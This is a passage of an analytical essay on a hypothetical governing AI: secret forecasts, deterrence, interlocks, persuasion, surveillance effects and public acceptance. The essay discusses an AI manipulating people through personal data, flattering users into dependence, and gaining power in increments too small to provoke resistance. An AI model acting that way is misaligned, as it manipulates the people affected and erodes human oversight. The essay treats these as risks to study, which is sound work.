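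The problem remains if the AI announces a probability that Dana will go. She can decide to go whenever the AI says 50% or less, and to stay at home whenever it says more. Any forecast above or below 50% will then favor the wrong outcome, and a forecast of 50% will treat her going as uncertain when she is certain to go. She could make the 50% forecast correct by tossing a coin to decide, but she has no reason to do so.

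Suppose Dana will do the opposite of whatever an AI tells her she will do. Even a more intelligent AI could not tell her its forecast and still be right. It could, however, forecast her choice correctly and keep the answer in a sealed envelope. Her freedom to defy the forecast therefore limits only what the AI can tell her, and doesn't prove that she is unpredictable.

Keeping such forecasts secret could solve this problem, but it conflicts with the idea that law should be public. Lon Fuller listed publishing its rules among the conditions a legal system must meet. A governing AI could publish all its rules and still keep its forecasts about individuals secret. But if it banned Dana from the city centre because of a secret forecast, she could not challenge the evidence. If it showed her the forecast, she could change her plans, and the forecast would no longer justify the ban.

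Acting on a forecast also makes it hard to check. Suppose the AI predicts that a man will attack his brother on Friday and sends an officer to stay with the man. If no attack happens, nobody can tell whether the officer prevented it or the AI was wrong. The AI could measure its accuracy by not acting on a random sample of its forecasts, but some people would then suffer attacks that it had predicted and could have stopped.

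Some secrecy is compatible with public law. Police already keep investigations secret and disclose the evidence at trial, and an AI with a narrow mandate could do the same with someone who was preparing a plague. The court could then examine the virus, but if the AI stops someone before he has done anything, the only evidence he can dispute is the forecast. Forecasts about groups are easier to publish. A city can announce that most fights happen when the bars close and put more officers on the street at that hour without accusing anyone.

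### Hayek's knowledge argument

In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued against central economic planning and gave a different reason to doubt that any central authority could know enough to govern well. Much of the knowledge needed to run an economy consists of small facts about particular times and places. A shipper, for example, may know that a certain vessel is about to sail half empty. Such facts are scattered among millions of people, change constantly, and are lost when officials summarise them in statistics.

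Hayek thought prices solve this problem. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less of it without needing to know why. Some of the knowledge involved is also tacit, meaning people can use it but can't fully put it into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who developed this idea, gave the example of riding a bicycle.

The point about scattered knowledge applies well to social conduct. A sister may know that her brother's insult is an old family joke, and that the same words from his wife would be a threat, but she might struggle to explain how she knows. Conduct also has nothing like a price. A company that misjudges its customers loses money, but no single figure shows when a rule about manners has made friendships colder. Customs, reputations and complaints carry some information, and Hayek argued in later work that traditions contain knowledge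 nobody can state. But a custom may also survive because it suits powerful people, as the long tolerance of wife-beating did.

Hayek's argument is much weaker against simple prohibitions. He favoured general laws partly because lawmakers can write them without knowing everyone's circumstances. An AI does not need to understand a family's jokes to forbid murder, so the objection largely does not apply to a narrow mandate, or to much of a criminal-law mandate. It still applies to a broad mandate, which would require the AI to judge details that only the people involved understand.

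One reply is that a superintelligence could gather this knowledge. Hayek was thinking of officials who read reports and statistics, whereas an AI could use its surveillance system, talk to millions of people at once and update its conclusions every second. Tacit knowledge isn't a complete barrier either, since neural networks already learn skills such as recognising faces from examples, without anyone writing down the rules. A forecaster who works with an AI company argues in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) that language models lack the tacit knowledge that comes from living, but largely compensate by doing far more research than a person can. He writes that a model can do work in half an hour that would take him a week.

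This reply is strong against the claim that no central authority could collect or process so much information, but less convincing about knowledge that does not exist yet. A couple may not know whether they can forgive each other until they have tried living together again, and no sensor can detect a decision that neither of them has made. The AI could try to predict their decision, but it would face the limits of individual prediction.

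People may also stop sharing what they know. The Dutch survey could improve its predictions by asking people whether they intended to have a child, and they had little reason to lie because saying yes had no consequences. If an AI asked people whether they intended to hit their brothers and sent an officer to everyone who said yes, it would soon get few honest answers.

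## Getting people to comply

An AI that knows a man is about to hit his brother still needs a way to stop him. It could lock the door between them, threaten the man with a penalty, pay him to stay away, or talk him out of wanting to do it. Governments already use all four methods, and each works only for some offences.

### Making the act impossible

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, quoted in Imaginari.es' *What things regulate?*, listed four things that regulate behaviour: law, social norms, the market and architecture. A city that wants to keep cars off the pavement, for example, can fine drivers, count on neighbours to complain, make legal parking cheaper, or put up bollards. The bollards are architecture, and they stop even drivers who don't know or care about the law.

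Lessig was mainly interested in the internet, where software can block people the way bollards block cars. A website that requires a password keeps intruders out instead of threatening to punish them. Lessig's *Code version 2.0* (2006) calls this regulation by code, and its first chapter is titled "Code Is Law".

In *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented*, Brownsword (2019) applies the idea to the physical world and calls it "technological management". It limits what people can do instead of setting legal rules about what they ought to do. After somebody flew a drone near London's Gatwick airport in December 2018 and the airport closed for two days, some people demanded a larger no-fly zone. Others wanted technological management, in the form of a device that would make it impossible to fly a drone there. Yudkowsky's Sysop, with its "illegal operation" errors, would manage all the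 matter in the solar system this way.

One device of this kind with a long record is the alcohol interlock, a dashboard breathalyser that keeps a car's engine from starting if the driver has drunk too much. Newer versions require further breath tests during the journey and a humming technique, so that an untrained friend cannot take the test instead. *Effectiveness of Ignition Interlocks for Preventing Alcohol-Impaired Driving and Alcohol-Related Crashes* (Elder, Voas and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 15 studies of convicted drink-drivers. In the nine that followed drivers with the device installed, the median risk of another arrest for drink-driving was a quarter of that in the comparison groups. Most of the comparison drivers had suspended licences, so a device that let people drive sober apparently prevented more drink-driving than an order not to drive.

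Drivers who accept an interlock may already be more careful, but the one randomised trial found a similar effect, with 64% fewer re-arrests among offenders assigned to an interlock programme. After the device was removed, the median risk rose to 93% of the comparison group's, so the drivers had not learned to behave differently.

The main weakness of interlocks is that people avoid them. Usually fewer than 10% of eligible American offenders entered the programmes, because many preferred a suspended licence. Some of these people drove anyway. When a court offered electronically monitored home arrest as the alternative, about two-thirds chose the interlock. A governing AI could prevent most of this avoidance by putting an interlock in every car, but the public may not accept that. Brownsword describes an American plan for cars that would not move unless people fastened their seat belts. The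 Department of Transportation estimated that the plan would save 7,000 lives and prevent 340,000 injuries a year, but Congress rejected it in 1974 as an intrusion into a private space.

Speed limiters are a more recent example. DCAS (2024), the agency that runs New York City's vehicles, reported that speeding fell by 64% after it fitted limiters to part of its fleet. Streetsblog NYC's *City's In-House Program Proves Speed Governors Work* (2026) gives a 49% reduction for vehicles with a history of speeding. Drivers could switch the limiter off, and did so hundreds of times in only 50 cars during the first four months of the trial, according to Streetsblog NYC's *City Workers Drove Slower in Speed Governor Pilot* (2023). The European Union requires speed assistance in new cars, but ETSC's *New York trial confirms ISA effectiveness* notes that a warning sound satisfies the rule.

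Emergencies are a good reason to let drivers switch off a speed limiter. A man taking a bleeding passenger to hospital may be right to speed. If the only obstacle is a fine, he can break the limit and explain himself to a court afterwards, but a limiter with no override would stop him. An AI could listen to his reasons and lift the limit, but he would then depend on its judgement at a critical moment.

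Making an act impossible also requires some object or place the offender cannot do without. Drink-driving needs a car, and a self-driving car removes the offence because it has no driver. Assault needs only a pair of hands, so to make it impossible the AI would have to keep people apart or keep a robot within reach of everyone.

Ződi and Bódig (2025) argue in *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?* that when a device leaves a driver no choice but to obey, the law's demands shift to the people who design, install and oversee the device. Control by code can therefore remain part of an ordinary legal system, as long as somebody is accountable for its effects on others. If a governing AI both designed and supervised the devices, there might be nobody to hold accountable.

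### Deterrence

Deterrence leaves an act possible and tries to make it a bad bargain. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker modelled offenders as people who weigh costs and benefits. In a simple version of his model, a person offends when

*G* > *p* × *F*

where *G* is the gain from the offence, *p* is the probability of punishment and *F* is the size of the penalty, measured in the same units as the gain. Suppose a theft is worth 100 to the thief. If the police catch 5% of thieves, the penalty has to exceed 2,000 to deter him. If an AI catches 99%, a penalty of just over 101 is enough. A society that detected nearly every theft could therefore abolish long prison sentences for thieves and still have fewer thefts, which is a real attraction of enforcement by AI.

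Punishing innocent people is unjust, and it also weakens deterrence. If people who obey the law are still punished with probability *q*, they gain less by obeying, and the condition becomes *G* > (*p* − *q*) × *F*. With a 5% chance of punishment for thieves and 1% for everyone else, the penalty in the example has to exceed 2,500.

In Becker's formula, a 5% chance of twenty years in prison is equivalent to one year for sure. Real offenders do not seem to see them as equal. Durlauf and Nagin use such comparisons, which hold the expected sentence constant, to separate the effects of certainty and severity. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) summarises a review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, who found that the certainty of being caught deters people far more than the punishment does. Even a very harsh penalty does little to deter people who think they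 will probably get away with a crime.

As Nagin's chapter *Deterrence* discusses, the prospect of getting caught may deter people partly because it brings informal penalties such as other people's censure. A shoplifter's family will learn about the theft whether the sentence is a week or a year. An AI that punished people in secret would therefore lose part of the deterrent effect.

The evidence on the speed of punishment is less settled. Tyler (2024) ranks swiftness behind certainty but ahead of severity. Nagin's chapter points out that swiftness has no clear effect even in theory, because people like to put off paying a fine but may prefer to get other punishments over with. A governing AI could punish an offence within seconds, but doing so would leave no time for an appeal and, if Nagin is right, might gain very little.

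Speed cameras are the closest existing thing to automatic enforcement. *Speed cameras for the prevention of road traffic injuries and deaths* (Wilson, Willis and colleagues, 2010) reviewed the research and found that every study reported reductions in speeding or crashes. Lib Dem Voice, a British political blog, quotes the review's figures for wider areas around the cameras, where crashes fell by 9% to 35% and crashes that killed or seriously injured someone fell by 17% to 58%. The review concluded that the cameras work, but that the studies were too different from one another and too weak to show how well. An earlier review, *Effectiveness of speed cameras in preventing road traffic collisions and related casualties*, found 14 observational studies and no randomised trials. Authorities often put cameras where there have recently been many crashes, and crashes there would probably have fallen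 somewhat anyway.

These studies also concern drivers who knew that most roads had no camera. Nobody has observed a society where 99% of offences lead to punishment. The research makes it reasonable to expect much less crime there, but it doesn't show how much less.

Some people would offend even then. Someone who plans to die in his own attack has no reason to fear prison, so in Becker's terms his gain exceeds any penalty the AI could threaten, even if it were certain to catch him afterward. Others are too drunk or angry to weigh the consequences. Punishment would not deter the thousands of potential mass murderers in Bostrom's estimate either. The AI would have to stop them physically by withholding the materials, intercepting the attack or locking them up. In a bulletin, the National Institute of Justice similarly describes prisons as good for keeping criminals off the street but unlikely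 to deter future crime.

### Rewarding the alternative

A government can also pay people to behave well. If a theft is worth 100 to a thief, a reward of 101 for leaving the goods alone should persuade him. After a singularity, when society might be enormously rich, an AI could perhaps afford many such rewards.

It is hard to decide whom to pay for good behavior. Suppose 2% of a million people would otherwise commit an assault this year. Paying everyone 100 for a year without violence would cost 100 million, or 5,000 for each of the 20,000 people the payments were meant to influence. Paying only the likely attackers would be much cheaper, but everyone else would then have a reason to look dangerous. It is usually better to make the lawful alternative easier. Free rides home from bars give drinkers a reason to leave their cars behind, and nobody can get more rides by threatening to drive drunk.

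Money can also change what people think of an act. The best-known evidence comes from a fine, but it matters for rewards too. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, where parents sometimes arrived late and forced a teacher to stay after closing time. For four weeks, they only counted the late parents. Six centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child for parents who were more than ten minutes late, while the other four changed nothing. Becker's formula predicts less lateness at the six centres, but lateness rose there and settled at almost twice its earlier level. The centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks, but lateness did not fall.

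Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2019) summarise the usual explanation, which is that parents had felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting, but the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that parents may not have known what the centre would do if they kept coming late, and learned from the fine that it would charge them 10 shekels. Either explanation could be why abolishing the fine didn't help, since parents could not easily recover the guilt or forget what they had learned.

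Under Becker's formula, an AI that detects nearly everything should use small, certain penalties, but these are also the penalties people are most likely to treat as prices. If the AI charged 101 for a punch in the face, a rich man might decide that hitting his brother was worth it. Rewards could do similar damage. A woman who visits her elderly father out of love may start to see the visits as a job once the AI pays her for them, and stop visiting when the payments end.

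The Haifa result does not hold for every fine. Today in Econ (2007), an economics blog, points out that the study did not test large penalties, which might have worked. In a French city that fined late parents, lateness had fallen after a year. The city had explained how lateness affected the staff, based the fine on how late the parents were and how much they earned, and kept the power to exclude a child. Parents were therefore unlikely to see the fine as the price of being late. An AI could probably prevent people from treating penalties as prices in the same way, by making clear that a penalty expresses disapproval and that further offences have worse consequences.

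### Persuasion

If the man no longer wants to hit his brother, the AI doesn't need a lock, penalty or payment to stop him. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best current evidence on how well AI can change minds. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Their partner was either an AI instructed to argue from information or a human trying to persuade them, and nobody told them which. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

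The human persuaders had strong incentives to win, including prizes of up to £1,000 for the best of the skilled groups. Compared with the control group, ordinary people moved opinions by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, the winners of a persuasion tournament by 7.2, elite debaters (including four world champions) by 8.3, and the AI by about 13. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

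The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They improved slightly, to 9.7 points, but the change could have been chance, and they still trailed the AI by about four. The AI normally wrote 294 words in less than a second, while a debater wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. The gap closed only when the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, when it did no better than the coached debaters. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from how much information it can fit into a conversation, and it may have no special insight into people.

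In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7p over the control group, and the AI increased it by about 21p.

When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared. Hackenburg and colleagues do not know whether repeated conversations would make the effects last. They also tested only text conversations between strangers, with paid participants who were free to decline. A friend or a doctor might be more persuasive than a stranger.

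A bigger limitation for a governing AI is that the study mostly measured opinions. Many people who hit their relatives already agree that it is wrong. To stop, they may have to control their temper or quit drinking, and a 14-minute conversation full of facts is unlikely to achieve that. The donations show that AI can influence actions too, but donating part of a small bonus is much easier than breaking a habit.

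### When persuasion becomes manipulation

Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation, but on a common view it works by getting around a person's judgement instead of informing it. If the AI changes the man's mind by telling him about the injuries his last punch caused, he has responded to a good reason. If it frightens him with an invented story about a prison, it has manipulated him, even though his brother is just as safe.

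The AI in these experiments falls somewhere in between. It argued with factual claims, but it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, more than anyone could check in 14 minutes. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted the change in opinion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods, since the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had lied. A person who gives in because the arguments keep coming has not really judged them, even if they are all true.

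A governing AI could also use personal information to manipulate people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports conflicting results on whether tailoring messages to the individual makes an AI more persuasive. One team found that messages written to match a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, while Hackenburg's earlier work found only small effects. A governing AI might have years of recordings from a person's home, far more information than either group of researchers had. It could learn that a woman agrees to almost anything when she is lonely, and choose to speak to her then.

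One useful test is whether the person would still accept the change after learning exactly how the AI brought it about. The man who heard about his brother's injuries probably would, but the woman might not once she knew why the AI had called at eleven at night. However, a sufficiently persuasive AI could also talk her into approving of its methods. It would therefore help to have other people examine the conversations, and to limit the AI to a pace that lets a listener think and answer back. That speed limit would have removed the AI's whole advantage over the coached debaters in the experiments.

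Drugs or brain surgery that remove the wish to offend are not persuasion. The robots in "With Folded Hands" cure unhappiness this way, and their patients cannot object afterwards.

### Matching the means to the mandate

An AI with a narrow mandate has to rely mainly on making acts impossible, because threats do not deter the few people it is meant to stop. A DNA synthesiser that cannot make a plague virus works equally well against careless, furious and suicidal users, and it barely restricts anyone else. Deterrence is still useful against the people a plotter depends on, such as a laboratory manager who might sell equipment without asking questions but fears losing his career. If mass destruction ever required only common household objects, the AI could not restrict access to them all and would have to find and restrain the plotters themselves.

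For a criminal-law mandate, moderate but certain penalties are the best general method, because people usually commit theft and fraud for gain and have time to think about the risk. The AI would need to present the penalties as condemnation, by holding hearings and punishing repeat offenders more severely, so that nobody treated them as a fee. Interlocks and limiters suit offences that depend on a machine. Violence between people who know each other is the hardest part of the mandate, because the attacker is often too angry to be deterred and needs no equipment. An officer at the door might prevent it, and so might an easy way for either person to move out before a quarrel turns violent.

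None of the four means suits a broad mandate well. A phone could block a cruel message, but to prevent cruelty at the dinner table the AI would have to interrupt people as they spoke. Penalties for rudeness would depend on judgements about intent that even perfect recordings may not settle, and some people would accept the penalty and be rude anyway. Rewards for kindness would make it hard to tell kindness from a wish for the reward. Persuasion fits better, since it leaves people free to ignore the advice, but its effects fade within months, so the AI would have to keep persuading everyone throughout their lives. Because the AI would also control the police, few people would feel free to ignore its advice.

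## What such control would do to society

Nobody has lived under a governing AI, so evidence about its social effects has to come from human governments that watched their citizens and from people who take advice from today's chatbots. Neither is a close match. East Germany's secret police recruited people's friends to spy on them, which an AI with its own sensors wouldn't need to do, and a chatbot can't arrest people who ignore its advice.

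### Safer homes and safer strangers

The most obvious gain would be less violence. The nearest historical parallel is the growth of European states, which took over the punishing of violence from families and local lords. The criminologist Manuel Eisner collected records suggesting that England had roughly 20 homicides a year per 100,000 people in the late Middle Ages and about one in the twentieth century. Literacy, trade and medicine also changed over those centuries, so stronger government may explain only part of the fall.

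People whom the law now protects badly have the most to gain. The World Health Organization estimates that nearly one in three women has suffered physical or sexual violence from a partner, or sexual violence from someone else. Much of it happens at home, where no police officer sees it, and the victim may depend on her attacker for money or somewhere to live. An AI with a criminal-law mandate could step in the first time she is attacked, rather than after repeated attacks. But it would protect her only from acts that the law forbids. English law did not treat rape within marriage as a crime until 1991, so an AI that enforced English law perfectly in 1990 would not have stopped it.

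Strangers could deal with each other more easily. The psychologist Toshio Yamagishi distinguished trust, which is expecting someone to behave well because of his character, from assurance, which is expecting it because he would lose by behaving badly. A woman who lends her car to a stranger because the AI would stop him from keeping it is relying on assurance. That is enough for most practical purposes, so people could hitchhike, take in lodgers and trade with strangers far more freely. They might also get less practice at judging whom to trust, which would matter if the AI ever failed.

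### Trust after the Stasi

The best evidence that surveillance can damage trust comes from East Germany. In the 1980s, its Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, had about 85,000 regular employees and 142,000 unofficial informers, who kept their ordinary jobs and secretly reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) examined whether people from the more heavily watched counties still differed from others long after the Stasi had gone.

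A simple comparison of counties could mislead, because the Stasi may have sent more informers to places where people already distrusted the state. East Germany's central government set nearly all policy, but each Stasi district office decided how to watch its own territory. Neighbouring counties on either side of a district border could therefore be much alike yet have quite different numbers of informers, so the researchers compared such pairs. To keep local peculiarities from distorting the result, they used only the part of each county's informer density that could be predicted from the average in the rest of its district. They also checked records from the 1920s and 1930s and found that the counties later watched more heavily had not differed from their neighbours in voter turnout, unemployment or self-employment.

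On average, a county had 38 active informers per 10,000 people, and the standard deviation between counties was 14. An extra 14 informers per 10,000 had these effects on people who had lived in the county in 1989:

- Their trust in strangers, which a survey measured in 2003 and 2008, was about 0.1 standard deviations lower.
- The share who intended to vote was 4.5 percentage points lower.
- Those in work earned about €84 a month less, roughly what the researchers would expect from 0.6 fewer years of schooling.
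- They spent 1.4 percentage points more of their time unemployed.

These figures come from the working paper, and the 2021 journal version also reports a lasting loss of trust. The effect on any one person's trust is small. If trust follows a bell curve, a person from the less watched county would be more trusting than a person from the more watched one about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Still, it is striking that a difference in the number of informers had a detectable effect 13 to 18 years after the Stasi closed.

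Every county had informers, so the study compares counties with more spying to counties with less. It measures the effect of the Stasi as a whole, including both betrayal by friends and punishment by the state. The state kept suspected critics out of university, blocked their promotions and made trouble for their relatives. Nobody knows how much of the lost trust came from the betrayals and how much from the punishments.

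Any extension to an AI is therefore a guess. If betrayal caused most of the damage, an AI that used only its own sensors might leave friendships alone. But under a system like Bostrom's, everyone would wear a camera and microphone, so friends would record each other whether they wanted to or not. If the punishments caused the damage, the AI's mandate would matter more than its sensors. People would have far more to fear from a friend's microphone if the AI acted on unkind remarks than if it acted only on plans for mass murder.

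### What people stop reading and saying

Surveillance may also discourage people from doing legal things, which lawyers call a chilling effect. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), that revealed large-scale internet surveillance. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) tested whether people then avoided certain Wikipedia articles.

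He chose 48 English articles that matched terrorism keywords on a list from the US Department of Homeland Security, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". Together they received 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. He also asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, so on average people did not expect to change their behaviour much.

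Average monthly views were about 19% lower after the disclosures than before. Because readership might have been changing anyway, Penney fitted a separate straight line to each period:

*Y* = *a* + *bt* + *cD* + *ds*

Here *Y* is the number of views in a month, *t* is the number of months since the start, *D* is 0 before the disclosures and 1 after them, and *s* is the number of months since the disclosures began. The coefficient *c* measures a sudden drop, and *d* measures a change in the trend. With all 48 articles, the drop was more than 30%. Penney removed the article on Hamas because two wars in Gaza had sent huge numbers of readers to it. Without it, the drop was just under 25%, and views went from growing by about 41,000 a month to falling by about 26,000.

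Some of that drop was unrelated to terrorism, because views of English Wikipedia as a whole fell by about 15% in the same month. Penney attributes the remaining 10 points or so to surveillance. He also compared the 30 articles likely to worry readers most with 23 articles about domestic security agencies, which should worry them less. Views of the first group fell by 26% and views of the second by 19%, although the second drop was not statistically significant. After he corrected for the tendency of neighbouring months to resemble each other, the figures were 25% and 7%. The estimated size of the chilling effect therefore depends a good deal on the statistical method.

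The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) praises the care Penney took but points out that he counted only views from desktop computers, at a time when readers were moving to phones. That shift could explain part of the long decline, but it is less likely to explain a sudden drop in one month, or why views of articles about terrorism fell further than views of articles about bridges and ports.

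Alan Salzberg, a statistician who gave evidence for the US government when Wikipedia's parent organisation sued the NSA, was a harsher critic. In *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019), he objects that views peaked in April 2013 and were already falling in May, before the disclosures. Penney's model assumes a break in June, so it would tend to find one there even if the real change came earlier. Salzberg adds that data up to 2018 show no long-term decline, even when corrected for mobile readers.

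In *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney* (2019), Penney answers that Salzberg relied too heavily on inspecting graphs and on articles such as "Pakistan", which few readers considered sensitive. He shows that the four most sensitive articles, on improvised explosive devices, dirty bombs, car bombs and ammonium nitrate, all fit his pattern. But people would also have looked up these subjects in April 2013, after bombs exploded at the Boston Marathon and a fertiliser plant containing ammonium nitrate blew up in Texas. Views of the ammonium nitrate article reached 138,000 that month, almost three times the average of the months on either side. Penney replaced that figure with the average and still found a drop in June, which helps his case for that article but doesn't remove the effect of the Boston bombing on views of the other three.

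The lawsuit ended in February 2023, when the Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal about state secrets (ACLU, *Wikimedia v. NSA*), and it did not settle the argument. A modest chilling effect in the summer of 2013 is plausible, especially since an earlier study found a 5% fall in Google searches for sensitive terms, but the evidence for a permanent effect is weak.

Still, Penney knew of no one the authorities had punished for reading Wikipedia, and some readers may have stayed away anyway. A governing AI's promise to ignore what people read would be hard to believe under preventive policing, because an interest in ammonium nitrate is the kind of clue a detector would use. Students, journalists and farmers would have to decide whether reading about it was worth the risk of an inspector's visit. The effect on open dissent could be larger, as the fall in Chinese protests after police bought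 facial recognition suggests.

### Breaking a law to find out that it is wrong

People sometimes learn that a law is bad by seeing others break it. In *We Should All Have Something to Hide* (2013), the cryptographer Moxie Marlinspike asks how voters could have decided to permit same-sex marriage if perfect policing had prevented every same-sex relationship. Nobody would have met a same-sex couple whose happiness was evidence that the law was wrong.

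English history shows how undetected lawbreaking can help change a law. In 1885, Parliament made "gross indecency" between men a crime, even in private. Many men broke the law without getting caught, and lived ordinary lives among people who gradually learned about them. The journalist Peter Wildeblood went to prison in 1954, wrote a book about it, and gave evidence to a government committee chaired by John Wolfenden. In 1957, the committee recommended legalising private acts between consenting men. Parliament did so in 1967 for men aged 21 or over in England and Wales, and abolished what was left of the offence in 2003.

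Civil disobedience is a more deliberate version, in which people openly break a law to protest it. In 1955, police in Montgomery, Alabama, arrested 15-year-old Claudette Colvin for refusing to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. She became one of the plaintiffs in the case that ended segregation on the city's buses. If a gate had kept Black passengers out of the front seats, she could not have refused to move or been arrested for it.

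This argument is stronger against preventing acts than against detecting them. In his first inaugural address, Ulysses Grant said that strict enforcement was the most effective way to get a bad law repealed. If the police of 1950 had caught every man who broke the 1885 law, the defendants would have included bishops, ministers and the sons of judges, and Parliament might have acted sooner. An AI that made the act impossible would leave no defendants to embarrass Parliament into acting.

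Defenders of a governing AI can reply that human law changes too slowly. It took 82 years to undo even part of England's 1885 law, and courts convicted tens of thousands of men in the meantime. As early as 1886, a wise ruler could have asked such men about their lives. It could also have looked at France, which had dropped its law against sodomy in 1791 without visible disaster, or suspended the English law in a few towns to observe the effects. This reply is convincing when the only question is whether an act harms anyone.

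This argument is less convincing when people disagree about what counts as harm. Many Victorians thought a relationship between two men was wrong in itself, so evidence about its consequences would not have changed their minds. An AI that followed majority opinion would have kept the law against it, and one that overruled the majority would have needed some other source of moral authority. The majority eventually changed its opinion because people came to know such couples, and an AI that prevented the relationships would also have prevented that change. The comparison with France also depends on countries having different laws, which a worldwide ruler might not allow.

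The AI's makers could keep much of the benefit by having it prevent only acts that cause irreparable harm. The AI could leave people able to break other laws, announce their reasons and defend themselves before a human jury. This narrow mandate almost entirely avoids the problem of stopping the lawbreaking that shows a law is mistaken, since nobody needs to release a plague to find out whether it should be banned.

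### Practice in moral judgement

People who can't do wrong may also forget how to judge what is right. Aristotle thought that people become just by doing just acts, much as builders learn by building. In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), the philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that machines could take away the practice that builds moral skill, much as factory machines once eroded craftsmen's skills. If a boy's phone blocks every cruel message he tries to send, he never sees a friend's hurt face or has to apologise, so he may know that a message is forbidden without understanding why.

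Nobody has directly tested whether people governed by an AI would lose their social judgement, but there is some evidence of people losing other skills after using AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to spot growths in the bowel. When these doctors worked without the AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before the AI was introduced. The study was not a randomised trial, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may account for some of the decline. The finding also may not apply to social judgement, because recognising a growth is a narrower skill than deciding whether to forgive a relative.

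People seem willing to take an AI's advice about their private lives. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), at the UK's AI Security Institute, report a trial with 2,302 people. Some participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, and 75% of them later said they had followed its advice. The advice left them no better off in the long run than people who had chatted with an AI about their hobbies. People can follow advice without giving up their own judgement, as they do when they take good advice from friends.

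Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found a more worrying effect in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. In experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a quarrel from their own lives, an AI that flattered its users made them more certain they were right and less willing to make peace, but they trusted it more. A governing AI with good goals would presumably avoid flattery, but people might still judge its advice by how pleasant it was.

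The most extreme deference appears to be uncommon. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found that fewer than one in a thousand carried a severe risk of the AI distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions. The rate was higher in conversations about relationships, which are central to social conduct. Some users asked Claude to pass moral judgement on people they knew, or to write whole messages to a partner, which they appeared to send unchanged. Because hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, even a low rate means many cases.

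These studies concern advice that people are free to ignore, whereas a governing AI would also remove options. Alcohol interlocks offer a small test of that effect. Once the devices were removed, drivers who had used them were rearrested at almost the same rate as the comparison group, so losing the option had apparently not weakened their judgement. But the interlock blocked only one act for a limited time, and drivers still had plenty of other decisions to practise on. Most people rarely consider robbing anyone and face their hardest moral choices at home and at work, so a criminal-law mandate would also leave them plenty of practice, while a broad mandate would remove those choices too.

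### Whether people would accept it

In 2021, IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about reducing the number of members of their national parliament and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. About 51% of the Europeans were in favour, with support reaching 66% in Spain, but 69% of people in Britain were opposed. Outside Europe, about 75% of Chinese respondents supported the idea and about 60% of Americans opposed it. Because the question combined removing politicians with giving power to an AI, someone who dislikes politicians might say yes for that reason alone. An AI with some seats also has far less power than a governing AI, because human members can outvote it.

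People are warier when asked about superhuman AI. In a 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, 64% said that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. Neither poll covered whether people would let a machine police their behaviour, and answers to hypothetical questions may change after a disaster or years of living with helpful machines.

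In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI called Diella as a minister and said it would make public contracts completely free of corruption. Diella had started that year as an assistant that helped people obtain official documents on a government website. Opposition politicians called the appointment unconstitutional. The presidential decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, so it had the title of minister but not the independence. In December 2025, a court put the director and deputy director of the state agency that developed Diella under house arrest while prosecutors investigated suspected rigging of public contracts. Whatever the outcome of that case, the public still has to trust the people who develop and run the software.

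Diella also shows how an AI could gain authority quietly. People first used it for a convenient service, and a politician then gave it a grander role without asking them. A governing AI might gain power in similar steps, each too small to start a revolt. For example, judges who usually follow an AI adviser might later be required to follow it.

A sudden transition would be more dangerous. Suppose a group expects to keep a share *s* of what it values under the AI, has a probability *p* of stopping the launch if it fights, and would pay a cost *c* for fighting, measured on the same scale. If defeat brings no further penalty, fighting is worthwhile when

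*p*(1 − *s*) > *c*

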